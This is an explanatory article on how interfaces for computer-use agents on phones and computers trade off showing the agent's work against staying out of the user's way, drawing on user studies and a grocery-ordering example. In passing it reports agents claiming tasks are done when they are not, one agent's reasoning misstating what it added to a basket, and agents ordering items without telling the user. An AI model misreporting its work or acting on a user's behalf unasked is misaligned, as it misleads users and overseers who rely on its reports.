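# Transparency and unobtrusiveness in interfaces for AI agents that act on a user's device

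## What can an agent on your device show you while it works?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a person's request by operating the interfaces of apps or websites, on a phone, in a browser or on a desktop computer. It taps buttons and fills in forms for the person. Companies have long used scripts to test apps and automate office routines, but Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of the field, *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, that such scripts followed fixed rules and needed frequent manual updates as layouts and workflows changed. In the newer agents, a large language model, usually one that can also interpret images, chooses each action as it goes, so the person can start the work with a request in ordinary words.

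These agents have reached ordinary phones. In March 2026, Google began letting its assistant, Gemini, operate six apps on certain Android models. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, found that by November the list of apps Google sends to phones running the stable version of Android included 114, although a few, such as Microsoft Word, did not yet work with the feature.

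### The agent's loop

On any device, the agent works in a loop. It reads the screen, usually from a screenshot, then chooses an action, performs it, and reads the screen again to check the result.

The documentation for Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes how Claude, the company's model, operates a computer through a separate program. Claude replies to a request with a structured instruction, such as a left click at a point 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 pixels from the top. It can choose from 17 operations, including typing, scrolling, dragging, waiting and zooming in on small print. The program carries out the instruction and reports back, with a new screenshot if Claude has asked for one, and Claude then issues its next instruction. This cycle repeats without user input until Claude replies with no further instruction or reaches a limit set by the developer.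 OpenAI's guide for developers, *Computer use*, describes much the same arrangement.

Models from both companies can also send several actions at once, such as a click followed by typing, and the program runs them all before it captures the screen. The model gets no image of the screens in between, so the trace (the record of the agent's steps) may hold fewer images than actions.

An agent can easily skip the check at the end of the loop. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had worked without looking at the result, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after each step and state in one sentence what the screenshot shows. According to *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on making agents' work verifiable and recoverable, agents' reports of what they have completed often differ from what has happened in the app. An interface that shows the agent's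 report without checking it will repeat any errors in it.

An interface designer therefore has screenshots, a list of actions and, in many systems, short model-generated descriptions of the next action to work with. Some of this material means little to a person. For example, a user can't tell from a click at (512, 742) what the agent has just put in the basket.

### An order of groceries

In a hypothetical example, a woman asks the agent on her phone to reorder last week's groceries. The agent opens the supermarket's app, finds the old order, searches for the items, adds them to the basket, picks a delivery slot and goes to the checkout. This takes about 40 steps over six minutes, or one every nine seconds, while she messages friends. Only two of the steps matter to her. Halfway through, the agent picks another brand of oat milk because her usual one is out of stock, and at the end the order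 has to be paid for.

The figures are invented but plausible. In an example from *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), an agent needs seven steps in a phone's interface to delete one video file. Johnson, in *Gemini task automation is slow, clunky, and super impressive*, reports that ordering her dinner took nine minutes. The two moments also have real counterparts. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, had Gemini add groceries to a basket in the Indian delivery app Blinkit, and Gemini left the final payment to him. 林 (2026), in *外媒實測Gemini在Pixel 10代辦*, a Chinese-language account of the same test, reports that Gemini sometimes picked the wrong product or a substitute that Singh did not want. When he asked it to repeat a coffee order, it once put everything from the old order back in the basket.

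### In front of the user or out of sight

In foreground execution, the agent works on the screen the user is looking at. She would see the supermarket's app open, the search field fill with letters and the basket grow, and she could not easily write a message in the meantime. In background execution, the agent works out of sight and she can keep using the phone.

The second arrangement is harder on phones because their operating systems normally tie a running app to the physical display, as *AOHP* (2026), a design for building agents into the operating system, points out. A virtual display, which is a screen that exists only in the device's memory, gets around this restriction. Gemini's phone automation runs on Google's *Android Computer Control* framework, which uses a virtual display.

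Where the agent works is a separate matter from how much the user can see. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) compares agents that operate the screen with agents that send commands straight to an app through its programming interface, or API. It rates screen agents as more transparent because the user can watch each click and each typed word, while the user of an API agent typically sees only the outcome. This is true when the screen agent works in the foreground, but in the background its clicks are as hidden as any API call unless the interface shows them.

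An agent can work in the background and still show the user what it is doing. Gemini runs in the background, but Singh could watch in a small window as it navigated an app, and 9to5Google describes a similar view with short captions above it, such as "Setting the pickup time." Running an agent in the foreground doesn't reveal everything, either. The woman in the example might watch the agent tap on a carton of oat milk and never learn that her usual brand had sold out.

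### Six things an interface can reveal

Transparency, in the broad sense, is how far the interface lets the user see what the agent has done, is doing and will do, and why. Some sources use the word more narrowly. Google's announcement *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) uses it to mean live notifications that let the user follow the task, step in or stop it. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (2026), Cheng, Liang and colleagues apply it to one item on a longer list, the agent's reasoning.

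The list by Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, is the more useful guide to what an interface could show. They studied nine agents that companies and research groups had announced in 2024 and 2025, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. They watched the demonstration videos and spent 30 minutes using each agent they could access. They drafted a set of themes from their notes and added some features they could imagine but had not seen. They then interviewed eight designers, engineers and researchers at a large technology company, in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, about what was missing and how much each theme mattered. The revised taxonomy has 21 subcategories in four categories: the user's request, the explanation of the agent's activities, the user's control over the agent, and the user's expectations of it. Six of the subcategories are about explanation.

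| What the interface may reveal | What this includes | In the grocery order |
|---|---|---|
| Where the action occurs | A mark on the part of the screen that the agent is operating; a history the user can return to | A coloured ring around "Add to basket" |
| What the action is | A description of the action; any other tools the agent calls on | "Adding oat milk" |
| The reasoning | The model's stated thoughts, the sources it consulted, how uncertain it is | "Usual brand sold out, choosing the nearest in price" |
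| The next step | The action the agent is about to take, and how it arrived at it | "Next: pay £62.40" |
| The plan | The whole sequence, and any changes to it along the way | "Find last order, fill basket, choose slot, pay" |
| The running status | Whether the agent is working, waiting or finished; whether the last step and the whole task succeeded | "18 of 24 items in basket" |

The woman with the groceries does not need all six. For the oat milk, she needs the agent's reason, or at least a description that names the brand she usually buys; a ring around a button doesn't help. The plan would not have warned her either, because the agent made it before finding the item out of stock, so she would need to be told about the change. For the payment, she needs to see the next step before the agent takes it, because even an accurate record comes too late once the shop has charged her card. Running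 status doesn't help at either point. For example, "18 of 24 items in basket" can be true just after the agent has added the wrong carton.

A "finished" status can also be false, because it is only as reliable as the check behind it. Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists mistakes that users should expect, including adding the wrong quantity of an item, forgetting an item and confirming that a task is done when it is not.

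The taxonomy has limits as a guide to phones. Only two of the nine agents, UI-TARS and AutoGLM, had versions for mobile devices, and all eight practitioners worked for the same company. More importantly, the taxonomy is only a list. Cheng and colleagues decline to call any design good or bad because, they say, a feature may be essential in one case and of little or no benefit in another. They later watched 20 people use a simulated agent, but the list itself is not evidence that showing any of these things helps.

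### Three ways of being in the way

Unobtrusiveness is how little the interface occupies the user's screen, input devices and attention while the agent works. A design can do well on one of these and badly on another, so it helps to assess each separately.

The most obvious drawback of showing an agent's work is that it takes up screen space. A phone mostly shows one app at a time, so the owner has no room for a conversation while an agent works in the supermarket's app in the foreground. When Google announced Gemini's phone automation, Android Authority noted that an advantage of running it in the background is that the task does not take up space on the screen. A small window showing the agent's progress takes up less space than the full display, but it may still cover the message that the owner is answering.

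An agent that shares the user's input devices is obtrusive even if its interface displays nothing. This is clearest on a desktop computer, where the agent and the user may share one pointer and one keyboard focus (the field that receives whatever anyone types). In Anthropic's tool, the typing instruction sends text to wherever the focus currently is. If the agent clicks on the supermarket's search field and the user then clicks back into her message before the agent types, the words "oat milk" end up in the message.

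The demand on the user's attention is harder to see in a screenshot. A notification covers only a narrow strip for a few seconds and doesn't block typing, but it can still interrupt her in the middle of a sentence. If the agent announced each of its 40 steps, she would get a notification every nine seconds. Cheng and colleagues report a worry among users that descriptions, screen recordings and other material about the agent's progress could add up to information overload. People also sometimes watch the agent without being prompted. Singh knew the feature was meant to free him for more important things, but he found himself gaping at the little window anyway. He attributed this to novelty, which presumably wears off.

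In the grocery order, transparency and unobtrusiveness conflict. If the agent works in the foreground, the owner can see the substitution and the payment, but she also sees 38 steps she has no use for and can't return to her messages for six minutes. If it works in the background and reports only at the end, she finishes her messages, but the agent may already have paid for an oat milk she would have refused. Google's advice to users also conflicts. In its announcement, Google says Gemini works in the background, "leaving you free to keep using your phone", while its help page describes monitoring the task as the most important protection against risk.

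## Why does showing the agent's actions get in the user's way?

When an agent works in the foreground, it and the user have to share a screen and controls built for one person. Engineers can remove most of this conflict by running the agent in the background, and several companies have done so. But any of the agent's work that the interface still shows takes some of the user's attention, and an agent does far more than anyone needs to see.

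### Two users, one set of controls

*UFO2* (2025), a paper on an agent system for Windows, reports that existing agents often take over the mouse and keyboard for long periods, making the computer effectively unusable until they finish. Zhang and colleagues note that the user can also disrupt the agent by moving the mouse, rearranging windows or changing what is in a field. In the grocery order, for example, if the user scrolls the page between the agent's screenshot and its click, a click meant for one carton of oat milk could add the product below it. The agent may also misread what happened. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenGCUA*, a report on an open system for computer-use agents, that an agent sharing a machine can't assume that its own actions caused every change on the screen.

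The simplest remedy is for the user and the agent to take turns. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes how Claude, when started from a terminal window, hides all visible apps except the terminal and those the user has approved. The apps come back when Claude finishes its turn or the user presses Escape. This prevents stray clicks, but it also hides any half-written message in those apps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is just as intrusive on Windows. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026) reports that Codex moves the pointer, types and takes over the foreground, and can't work in the background while the user carries on in the same session.

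An agent can operate many apps without moving the pointer or bringing a window to the front. Apps commonly describe their buttons and fields to the operating system, partly so that screen readers can announce them to blind users. An agent can press buttons through this description, which is called the accessibility tree. The software that Zhou and colleagues built tries this method first. If that fails, it sends a click to one particular window. It uses the real pointer and keyboard only as a last resort, after coordinating with the user. Nous Research says its agent, Hermes, works in the background on macOS, Windows and Linux, so Windows itself does not impose the restriction on Codex. On the Mac, OpenAI has given Codex its own cursor. Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026) reported that Claude gained a background mode in September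 2026.

An agent can still get in the user's way when it works in the background. Both may need the same app, so OpenAI advises Mac users who want to keep browsing to have Codex use a different browser. Some tasks also need the full screen, and Claude asks permission the first time this happens in each session, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*.

A model can also bring a window forward unnecessarily. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3.8-Max was working on an Amazon page that was not in front, and it took a screenshot of the whole desktop. The screenshot showed the login page of Taobao, another shopping site, so the model brought the Amazon page forward and took a second screenshot. A user typing on the Taobao page would probably have lost her place. GPT-6 Astra, working on the same task, captured the Amazon page directly.

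Even when the agent works out of sight, the panel for talking to it can block the screen. Android Authority noted that Android users couldn't minimise the panel in which they talk to Gemini, so they were locked in until they were done. Google has since begun to let users shrink it to a floating bubble. Tom's Guide's *Gemini just got a 'floating bubble' multitasking upgrade that's a game changer* dates the change to 4 September.

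### The cost of looking

An agent that never touches the user's pointer can still distract her. Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calm Agent* that a person's main work and her dealings with an agent draw on the same limited attention. They cite SEEV, a model of where people look based on four factors: how salient something is, how much effort it takes to look, how much the person expects to see something new, and how valuable the information is. By this account, a live view of an agent is hard to ignore because it moves, takes little effort to look at, and shows something new every few seconds, even though most of the agent's steps don't matter to the user. *Calm Agent* is a position paper illustrated with a prototype, so evidence on how much such distractions disrupt the user's work has to come from elsewhere.

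The best evidence predates these agents. *The Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance, Annoyance, and Anxiety* (Bailey, Konstan and Carlis, 2001) started from a similar problem, which is that an "automating application" typically engages the user as soon as it needs her input or has feedback for her, whatever she is doing. *On the need for attention-aware systems* (Bailey and Konstan, 2006) describes the 2001 paper's experiment, which had 50 participants, in much more detail.

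Each person did 18 short tasks, such as adding up four-digit numbers, counting how often a word appeared in a table or filling in a registration form. Another 12 tasks popped up, each taking about 20 seconds, in which the person chose a title for a news summary or decided whether to buy or sell shares. Half the participants got the pop-ups midway through a main task, in a window that covered their work, and had to respond immediately. The other half got them between main tasks.

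Bailey and Konstan timed the main tasks, excluding time spent on the pop-ups. People interrupted midway through some tasks took longer on those tasks than on the ones without interruptions. Pop-ups between tasks had no significant effect on speed.

| Main task | Time without interruption | Time when interrupted midway | Slowdown | Extra annoyance, compared with pop-ups between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
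| Adding | 31.5 s | 39.1 s | 24% | 68% |
| Counting | 15.3 s | 19.3 s | 27% | 106% |
| Reading a passage | 45.9 s | 49.3 s | 7% | 31% |
| Reading a diagram | 34.7 s | 38.3 s | 10% | 41% |
| Selecting words | 16.2 s | 18.9 s | 16% | 50% |
| Filling in a form | 31.3 s | 32.4 s | 3% | 40% |

Adding and counting suffered most, perhaps because people have to keep a running total in their heads, whereas a half-filled form shows them where they stopped.

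People interrupted midway also made about two errors in every ten tasks, compared with one in ten for the other group. They made errors no more often in interrupted tasks than in uninterrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that expecting an interruption took up some of the participants' attention throughout. Their anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80, rose by 11.7 points over the session, compared with 6.3 for the other group.

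The evidence on speed is weaker than the percentages suggest. The two groups did not differ in overall time on the main tasks, which Bailey and Konstan attribute to large differences in speed between individuals.

A second experiment found no slowdown. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) looked for better and worse moments to interrupt someone within a single task. They first showed 25 people screen recordings of a person working and asked them to note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that an interruption would do least harm at the breaks most viewers noted, such as just after the person had corrected a spelling mistake.

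They then gave 16 people documents to edit, news clips to summarise and publications to find online. A full-screen news item appeared at a predicted good moment, a predicted bad one, a random one, or not at all. Annoyance was 56% higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, and people rated the program as less respectful of their work. But the timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly people got back to them. The log recorded only whole seconds, so it could have missed small delays. Together with the 2006 results, these findings are stronger evidence that badly timed interruptions annoy people than that they slow people down.

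### From pop-ups to agents

The interruptions in both experiments were more disruptive than much of what an agent displays. Each pop-up covered the person's work and required an immediate answer. A confirmation request that blocks the screen is similar, but a user can ignore a caption in the corner. The 2006 finding about errors may still apply to captions, since a user who knows that the agent might need her input is also waiting for a possible interruption. This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment could ignore the pop-ups.

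Agents may be more disruptive than the pop-ups in another respect. The pop-up window contained everything the person needed to answer. If an agent asks about oat milk, the user has to remember what she ordered and work out how far the agent has got. Jin and colleagues note that users of today's agents have to read back through earlier messages to do this. Then she also has to find her place in her own work again.

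Bailey and Konstan conclude that holding information back until the user finishes a task, often for only a few seconds, would avoid much of the harm. An interface can delay a notification this way if it can tell when the user has reached a break. It can't delay the agent's steps in foreground execution, because the screen shows them as they happen. In the grocery order, the screen would change every nine seconds, and a change would coincide with the end of one of the woman's messages only by chance.

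### More than anyone can read

A full account of an agent's work is long. Zhou and colleagues tested several models on four tasks on real Macs, including filling in a PDF form and comparing hotels. The five models they summarise averaged between 34.5 and 67.3 steps per task. Each step is one response from the model and may contain a short program with several actions, so a list of every click could be even longer.

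The reasoning text behind those steps is even longer. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen3.8-Max produced an average of 50,200 tokens of reasoning per task. At the usual rough rate of three English words to four tokens, that is over 37,000 words, or more than two hours of reading. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 2,600 tokens on the same tasks, or some 2,000 words. An interface that printed all the reasoning would show almost 20 times as much text with Qwen3.8-Max as with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra completed all four tasks and Qwen3.8-Max completed three, so the longer reasoning didn't produce better results, although four tasks are too few to rank the models. Much of the text would also be useless to a user. In an earlier run, Qwen3.8-Max produced 2,030 tokens of reasoning for a step that only took a screenshot.

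Before designing the status signals in *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked people how they dealt with this kind of output. They surveyed 15 users of generative AI tools for text, images and code, and spent 30 to 60 minutes with each of three experts on computer-use agents, who demonstrated how they normally worked. One had an agent summarise new papers and produce weekly stock charts, and the other two were researchers who studied agents. All three described the agents' feedback as overwhelming. Two dealt with dense text in a terminal, and the third with a mixture of screenshots, actions and reasoning.

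Twelve participants left an AI tool running on long or complex jobs and turned to something else. The tools showed little about their progress, so some people checked manually. Two switched windows with Alt+Tab, another looked back "from time to time", and a fourth kept checking for fear of losing the flow of the work. The checks were disruptive, but they spared people from having to catch up after a long absence, which often meant scrolling through logs or chat histories.

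Too much feedback and too much checking can both result from an interface that doesn't show the agent's status at a glance. If the only feedback is a complete log in another window, the user has to switch to it and read it to find out whether the agent is stuck. Hiding the log wouldn't spare her from checking if she still wanted to know.

The study provides little evidence about computer-use agents, because only three of its 18 participants were experts on them. The other 15 answered questions about chatbots, image generators and coding tools. Chang and colleagues chose this mix because few computer-use agents were available in 2025, and those succeeded at only about 60% of even basic tasks. People may check on a more reliable agent less often.

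### When visible work does no harm

A second monitor can show the agent's work without covering the user's own. In the study by Chang and colleagues, one participant used a second monitor to watch an AI tool, and another participant split the screen. But if the agent uses the real pointer, as Codex does on Windows, the user still can't work on the other monitor.

Foreground execution also doesn't get in the user's way when she is away from the computer. Someone who gives Codex a long task on her Windows computer and goes to lunch loses no working time, and she can check on the task from her phone.

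Extra feedback doesn't always hurt performance, even on a single screen. When Chang and colleagues later tested their signals on 30 people, they found no significant loss on the main task, although one participant complained of split attention.

Speed also helps. A participant who wrote code liked suggestions that appeared directly in the text, because they came quickly enough to use without looking elsewhere. A computer-use agent could be as quick when it changes a single setting in two or three steps, but not when it takes nine minutes to order dinner.

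Sometimes the user wants to see the steps. Anthropic suggests having Claude click through a new app to find out whether any screen crashes, or shrink a window until a layout fault appears. Watching this is part of the developer's work. Someone who asks an agent to change a phone setting because she wants to learn how to do it herself would probably also want to see the steps, though none of the studies above tested that case.

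People also choose to watch when a mistake would be serious. One survey participant stayed with ChatGPT "for important tasks" so they could pause it or revise the request. Google tells Gemini users to be extra watchful when a task is important or a mistake could be a problem. The woman with the groceries might ignore the agent while it fills the basket, then put her messages aside to watch it at the checkout.

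## Why do users distrust an agent that works out of sight?

A user who lets an agent order her groceries in the background can't tell whether it is making progress, what it has decided for her, or what data it is reading, and she can't stop it before it makes a mistake. People who have used computer-use agents raise all four problems. But they also distrust agents because agents make mistakes. Researchers have not separated this distrust well from distrust of hidden work, and in the most detailed study of what users want to see, the agent worked in full view.

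### What the user misses

*Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 221 Reddit posts about things going wrong with agents that operate a screen, selected from 1,850 posts, and on later interviews with 14 people who had used such an agent.

Interviewees described agents that stopped responding, got stuck in pop-up windows, or repeatedly clicked into a page and back out. These agents were also slow, and a slow agent looks much like a stuck one from the outside. One Reddit user reported that an agent took more than two hours to do something the user could have done in three minutes. In the grocery order, if the phone shows nothing for four minutes, the agent could be choosing a delivery slot or it could be stuck.

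An agent also has to fill gaps in the user's request, and a user who doesn't see it happen may never find out. One agent ordered two items without telling the user. Even if the woman likes the substitute oat milk, she might object that the agent didn't ask. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out that when an AI system acts, the user has to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the system should have acted at all.

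Some agent actions happen too quickly for the user to object. One interviewee lost all the footage from a long screen recording because the agent accidentally clicked the stop button. A user who was watching might not have prevented the click, but would have known about it immediately.

Users also worry about what the agent reads. One Reddit user noted that agents take a screenshot after every move or click, so a bank balance or private message could end up in one. Others asked whether an agent that had logged in once would stay logged in, and where the data went. Participants in *PrivWeb* (2025) did not fully understand what such agents collect. Running the agent in the foreground would address only some of these concerns, because a user who watches can see which apps it opens but not what data the company keeps.

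These accounts don't show how common the problems are, because the search terms included "mistake" and "fault", and Zhang, Chen and colleagues discarded posts that didn't concern problems. Some posts also describe fears, such as an agent deleting everything on a computer, rather than something that happened to the writer.

### A researcher playing the agent

In the second phase of their study, Cheng and colleagues watched 20 people react in real time to an "agent" that was secretly a researcher, a set-up called the Wizard-of-Oz method. The participants were 14 engineers, three designers and three product managers from the same company. All had at least seen or read about computer-use agents.

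Ten participants tried to book a holiday home on Airbnb, and ten shopped on Apple's website. Each participant typed requests into a chat window, and the researcher, in another room, carried them out on the real website with a mouse and keyboard. The participant watched over a video call and could press a button to interrupt. The researcher made some of the runs go wrong on purpose. At the end of the session, Cheng and colleagues revealed that a person had been carrying out the requests.

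| Type of run | Holiday home | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Find a trip to Springfield, when there are several Springfields | Learn about Apple TV, when several products match |
| Normal | Find a home in San Diego for two adults and a dog | Find a yellow iPad with the smallest storage |
| Stuck | Show only waterfront homes under $500 a night; the agent can't find the option and goes round in a loop | Compare the iPad with an iPad mini in the same colour; the agent can't find yellow and goes round in a loop |
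| Wrong result | Book for certain dates; the agent selects others | Add a warranty; the agent selects the wrong one |
| Risky | Pay for the booking | Ask about the warranty; the agent opens a chat with customer service |

Some participants objected to the agent making silent assumptions about the ambiguous requests. One designer did not want it to pick a product, because they might have wanted the other one and never learned that it existed. Others were happy for the agent to guess when the options hardly differed, or when it could work out the answer from what it knew about the user. An engineer compared it to a personal assistant, who would know which city the engineer was in. Participants also wanted to be told about any departure from an agreed plan, especially during a purchase.

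Cheng and colleagues report that errors can sometimes undermine trust, but they did not measure how much or how fast. 9to5Mac's *Apple study looks into how people expect to interact with AI agents* overstates this result by saying the study found that trust breaks down quickly when agents make "silent assumptions" or errors.

Familiarity with the app mattered too. Participants were comfortable handing over work in an interface they knew well, but wanted to see the intermediate steps in an unfamiliar one, even if little was at stake. One engineer, for example, would want the agent to go step by step when registering a bus card for the first time. Someone new to a website presumably can't predict what the agent will do there, and may not recognise a mistake when it happens.

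People also wanted different things depending on whether they were exploring or carrying out a decision. For a definite task, one participant imagined the agent doing everything and perhaps reporting back at the end. For a trip to an unfamiliar country, another wanted to build up a map of the options together with the agent. A person who is still exploring hasn't decided what she wants, so an agent that quietly picks one option may rule out another she would have preferred. However, participants were more forgiving of errors in exploratory tasks.

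When an action had real consequences, participants wanted to approve it first. One was happy for the agent to log in and add a payment method without comment, as long as it stopped just before the final step. An engineer thought people would let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked correctly a few times, but would hesitate over larger sums. Other actions caused concern too. One participant found it "a bit scary" when the agent opened the customer service chat, because they thought a voice call was about to start.

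Participants said the agent's actions should always be visible on the screen, but they generally agreed that they wouldn't watch everything in real use, because then the agent would save them little time. Some would rather do their own work while the agent ran in the background, particularly if the task was low-risk or they were confident in the agent. One participant pointed out that an interrupt button is not enough for someone who isn't watching.

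These findings are weaker evidence about hidden agents than they seem. Nobody in the study used an agent that worked out of sight, so their comments about background execution only predict how they would react to one. The participants were also colleagues of the researchers and may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

### Choosing what to hide

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, let people decide how much an agent should show. They gave 14 employees of a technology company half an hour to design an agent for a coffee chain's website. The employees then ran their agents on the site, using a real account with payment details. Participants could display the name of each action, a description of it, the model's reasoning, or any combination, and could turn on a marker for the agent's next click.

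The participants' choices varied widely. One hid all the actions to avoid information overload. Another showed as much as possible, then found that this produced "way too much text". Some added descriptions or reasoning, hoping users would trust the agent more.

Several participants expected customers to want less detail than they themselves needed. One showed only the names of actions, then asked the agent to recommend items with oat milk. The agent went through the menu one category at a time, and the participant couldn't understand its strategy or tell whether it was working properly.

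The model's reasoning was more useful after the run than during it. One participant struggled to follow the agent live because, when it stopped on a page, they didn't know whether it was thinking, had already chosen something or was waiting for the page to load. Seven participants paused the agent to keep up. They had to follow the website and the chat panel at once, and they were partly looking for faults in their own designs. A customer ordering coffee would have less reason to read the model's reasoning, during the run or after it.

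The participant who had hidden the agent's actions did not notice when it added four croissants to the basket. But people who watched the actions also missed quick steps, and the agent's reasoning did not always match what it had done. In one run, the agent added a medium latte but reported in its reasoning that it had added a large one.

### The appeal of visible effort

People may also prefer an agent they can see because it looks as if it is working hard for them. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, had 266 people search for flights on a mock travel site. Some got their results at once, and the rest waited between 10 and 60 seconds. While they waited, half saw only a progress bar, and the other half also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone got the same flights. People who saw the list rated the value of the service 5.36 on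 average on a seven-point scale, and those who saw only the bar rated it 4.96.

In a second experiment, 118 people tried two sites, one of which gave its results instantly. When the slower site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

The list does not seem to have worked by informing people how much searching was going on. Buell and Norton showed some people a message that the site was preparing to search 100 sites, followed by 30 seconds of the progress bar. These people later guessed that it had searched 53 sites on average, while those who watched the changing list guessed 28. But the list got a higher rating, 5.13 compared with 4.49 for the message and bar and 3.82 for the bar alone. People who watched the list felt no less uncertain during the wait than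 those who saw only the bar.

Buell and Norton argue that visible effort makes people grateful, and that this gratitude raises their opinion of the service. The ratings fit this account, but participants gave them all in one questionnaire at the end, so it's unclear whether the gratitude came first. In another experiment, the ratings did not differ significantly between a site that searched 3 sites and one that searched 36.

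An agent's live view could please users in the same way without telling them anything useful. For example, a coloured ring moving around the supermarket's app makes the agent look busy whether or not it is choosing the right milk.

The effect has limits. On a mock dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and then got an unattractive match rated the service at 2.47, compared with 3.24 for those who got the same match instantly. An agent that visibly works hard and then buys the wrong thing might annoy people more than a silent one. The participants also had nothing to do but wait, for a minute at most. Someone who spends six minutes writing messages while the agent works may not care how hard it appears to be working.

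Experiments on chatbots suggest something similar. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that an AI answer did worse when it appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually, but slowing the gradual version down brought no further benefit. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people took moderate pauses as a sign of thought, and their trust ratings stayed high even with 20-second delays.

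Extra trust can also do harm. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made hiring decisions with advice from an AI system. Those who saw the system's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of knowledge that only they had.

### Distrust in words and in behaviour

An interface should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the agent is at the task in hand. It is hard to tell from interviews whether users trust hidden agents less than the agents' reliability warrants, so it helps to look at how users behave.

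Chang and colleagues found in their survey that users checked on agents repeatedly, but this doesn't necessarily indicate distrust, because even a user who trusts an agent completely has to find out when it has finished. When they later compared status displays, trust ratings didn't differ between the displays.

Avoidance is better evidence of distrust. One person interviewed by Zhang, Chen and colleagues refused to use an agent with sensitive business documents, another ran one on a second device to restrict what it could reach, and a third limited the agent's running time and how much text it could process. These are self-reports, but each precaution had a downside for the person who took it. At least the first two were attempts to protect data or limit access, which a live view of the agent's clicks would not have done.

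The croissant example suggests that hiding an agent's actions can also have the opposite effect. The participant who hid them missed the mistake and did not become more suspicious of the agent. A customer in the same position might have paid for all four croissants.

How much distrust is warranted depends on how often the agent goes wrong, what a mistake costs, and how easily the user could catch it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent buys the wrong oat milk, at £2 a carton, in one order out of ten. The average loss is 20p an order, which hardly justifies six minutes of watching. Suppose it also sends a £62.40 order to an old address once in a hundred orders, and the money is lost. This mistake costs about 62p an order on average, but the user could prevent it by looking at the checkout page for ten seconds, so her distrust would be reasonable at that step but excessive during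 the rest of the order.

She can only make this estimate if she has some idea of the agent's error rate, which is hard to get when the agent always works out of sight. One participant in the study by Cheng and colleagues noted that watching an agent scroll through rentals would show them that it had looked at only six. It may make sense to watch only the first few runs of a task. But a good record with groceries is little evidence of how the agent will do on a website it has never used.

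### When hiding does no harm

Some people don't want to see the work. One engineer in the study by Cheng and colleagues asked to be able to turn off all intermediate reports. An interviewee in the study of unintended consequences complained that an agent occupying the screen could exhaust their patience even when it worked efficiently. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found that some users treated agents as "thought partners" and others as tools for getting things done, and that users differed in how much initiative they wanted an agent to take. It also found that agents could lose users' trust by acting on matters of personal preference without confirming what the user wanted.

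Hiding the agent's steps should do little harm when the user has a specific goal, knows the app, can undo the result and can tell from the result whether the task went well. Changing a phone setting usually meets all four conditions. Filling a supermarket basket does too, provided that the agent stops before paying and the user checks the basket. If the agent has added four croissants instead of one, she can remove three without having watched it add them.

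Users need to see how an agent reached its result, even when they can undo it. An agent searching for a holiday home might consider only six out of several hundred and still recommend a pleasant one. If the user sees only the recommendation, she can't tell how few homes the agent considered, so she has no reason to ask it to look again, even though the search is easy to repeat.

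## Can an overlay that appears only when needed give users both?

An agent can work in the background for most of a task and show a just-in-time overlay only when the user has something to check or decide. In the grocery order, the overlay would appear twice in six minutes, once for the oat milk and once for the payment. If the woman spent ten seconds on each, she would lose 20 seconds of messaging instead of six minutes, and she would still see the two steps that matter to her. But the agent has to judge correctly when to show the overlay and what to put in it.

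The most direct test of the idea is *AgentLens* (2026), which describes a phone agent of the same name. Before building the agent, the team ran several rounds of formative studies to find out what it should do. Users preferred a hybrid, in which the agent works in the background and appears when needed, but no single form of display suited every task. The abstract doesn't give the number of people in these studies or what they tried, but participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues had similar preferences.

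### Whole screen, part of it, or a new card

AgentLens adds "communication actions", which are directed at the user, to the usual tapping, typing and scrolling. The model presumably chooses them the same way it chooses any other action. For example, if the user's usual oat milk is sold out, the model can show the user something instead of tapping on another carton. This is flexible, because nobody has to write a separate rule for every supermarket's app. It also means that the same model fills the basket and decides when the user needs to know about it.

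AgentLens can show the user three kinds of overlay. "Full UI" is the app's whole screen and "Partial UI" is a piece of it. "GenUI" is a new interface that a model generates for the occasion, such as a card with a question and two buttons. In the grocery order, they might look like this:

| Overlay | When the oat milk is sold out | Before the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Whole screen | Shows the search results, with the other brands and their prices. Hides her messages and the agent's reason for its choice. | Shows the checkout page as the supermarket designed it. Hides her messages and anything further down the page. |
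| Part of the screen | Shows the new carton and its price. Hides the other brands. | Shows the total and the "Pay" button. Hides the delivery address if it is elsewhere on the page. |
| Generated card | Shows a question ("Your usual brand is sold out. Which of these two?") and the options the model picked. Hides the options it passed over. | Shows the total, the address and the changes from last week on one card. Hides whatever the model left out. |

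For the oat milk, the generated card is probably the best of the three. The woman's usual brand is in last week's order and the alternatives are in the search results, so the app may have no single screen that shows both. The decision is also small, so a card that leaves out a fourth brand does little harm.

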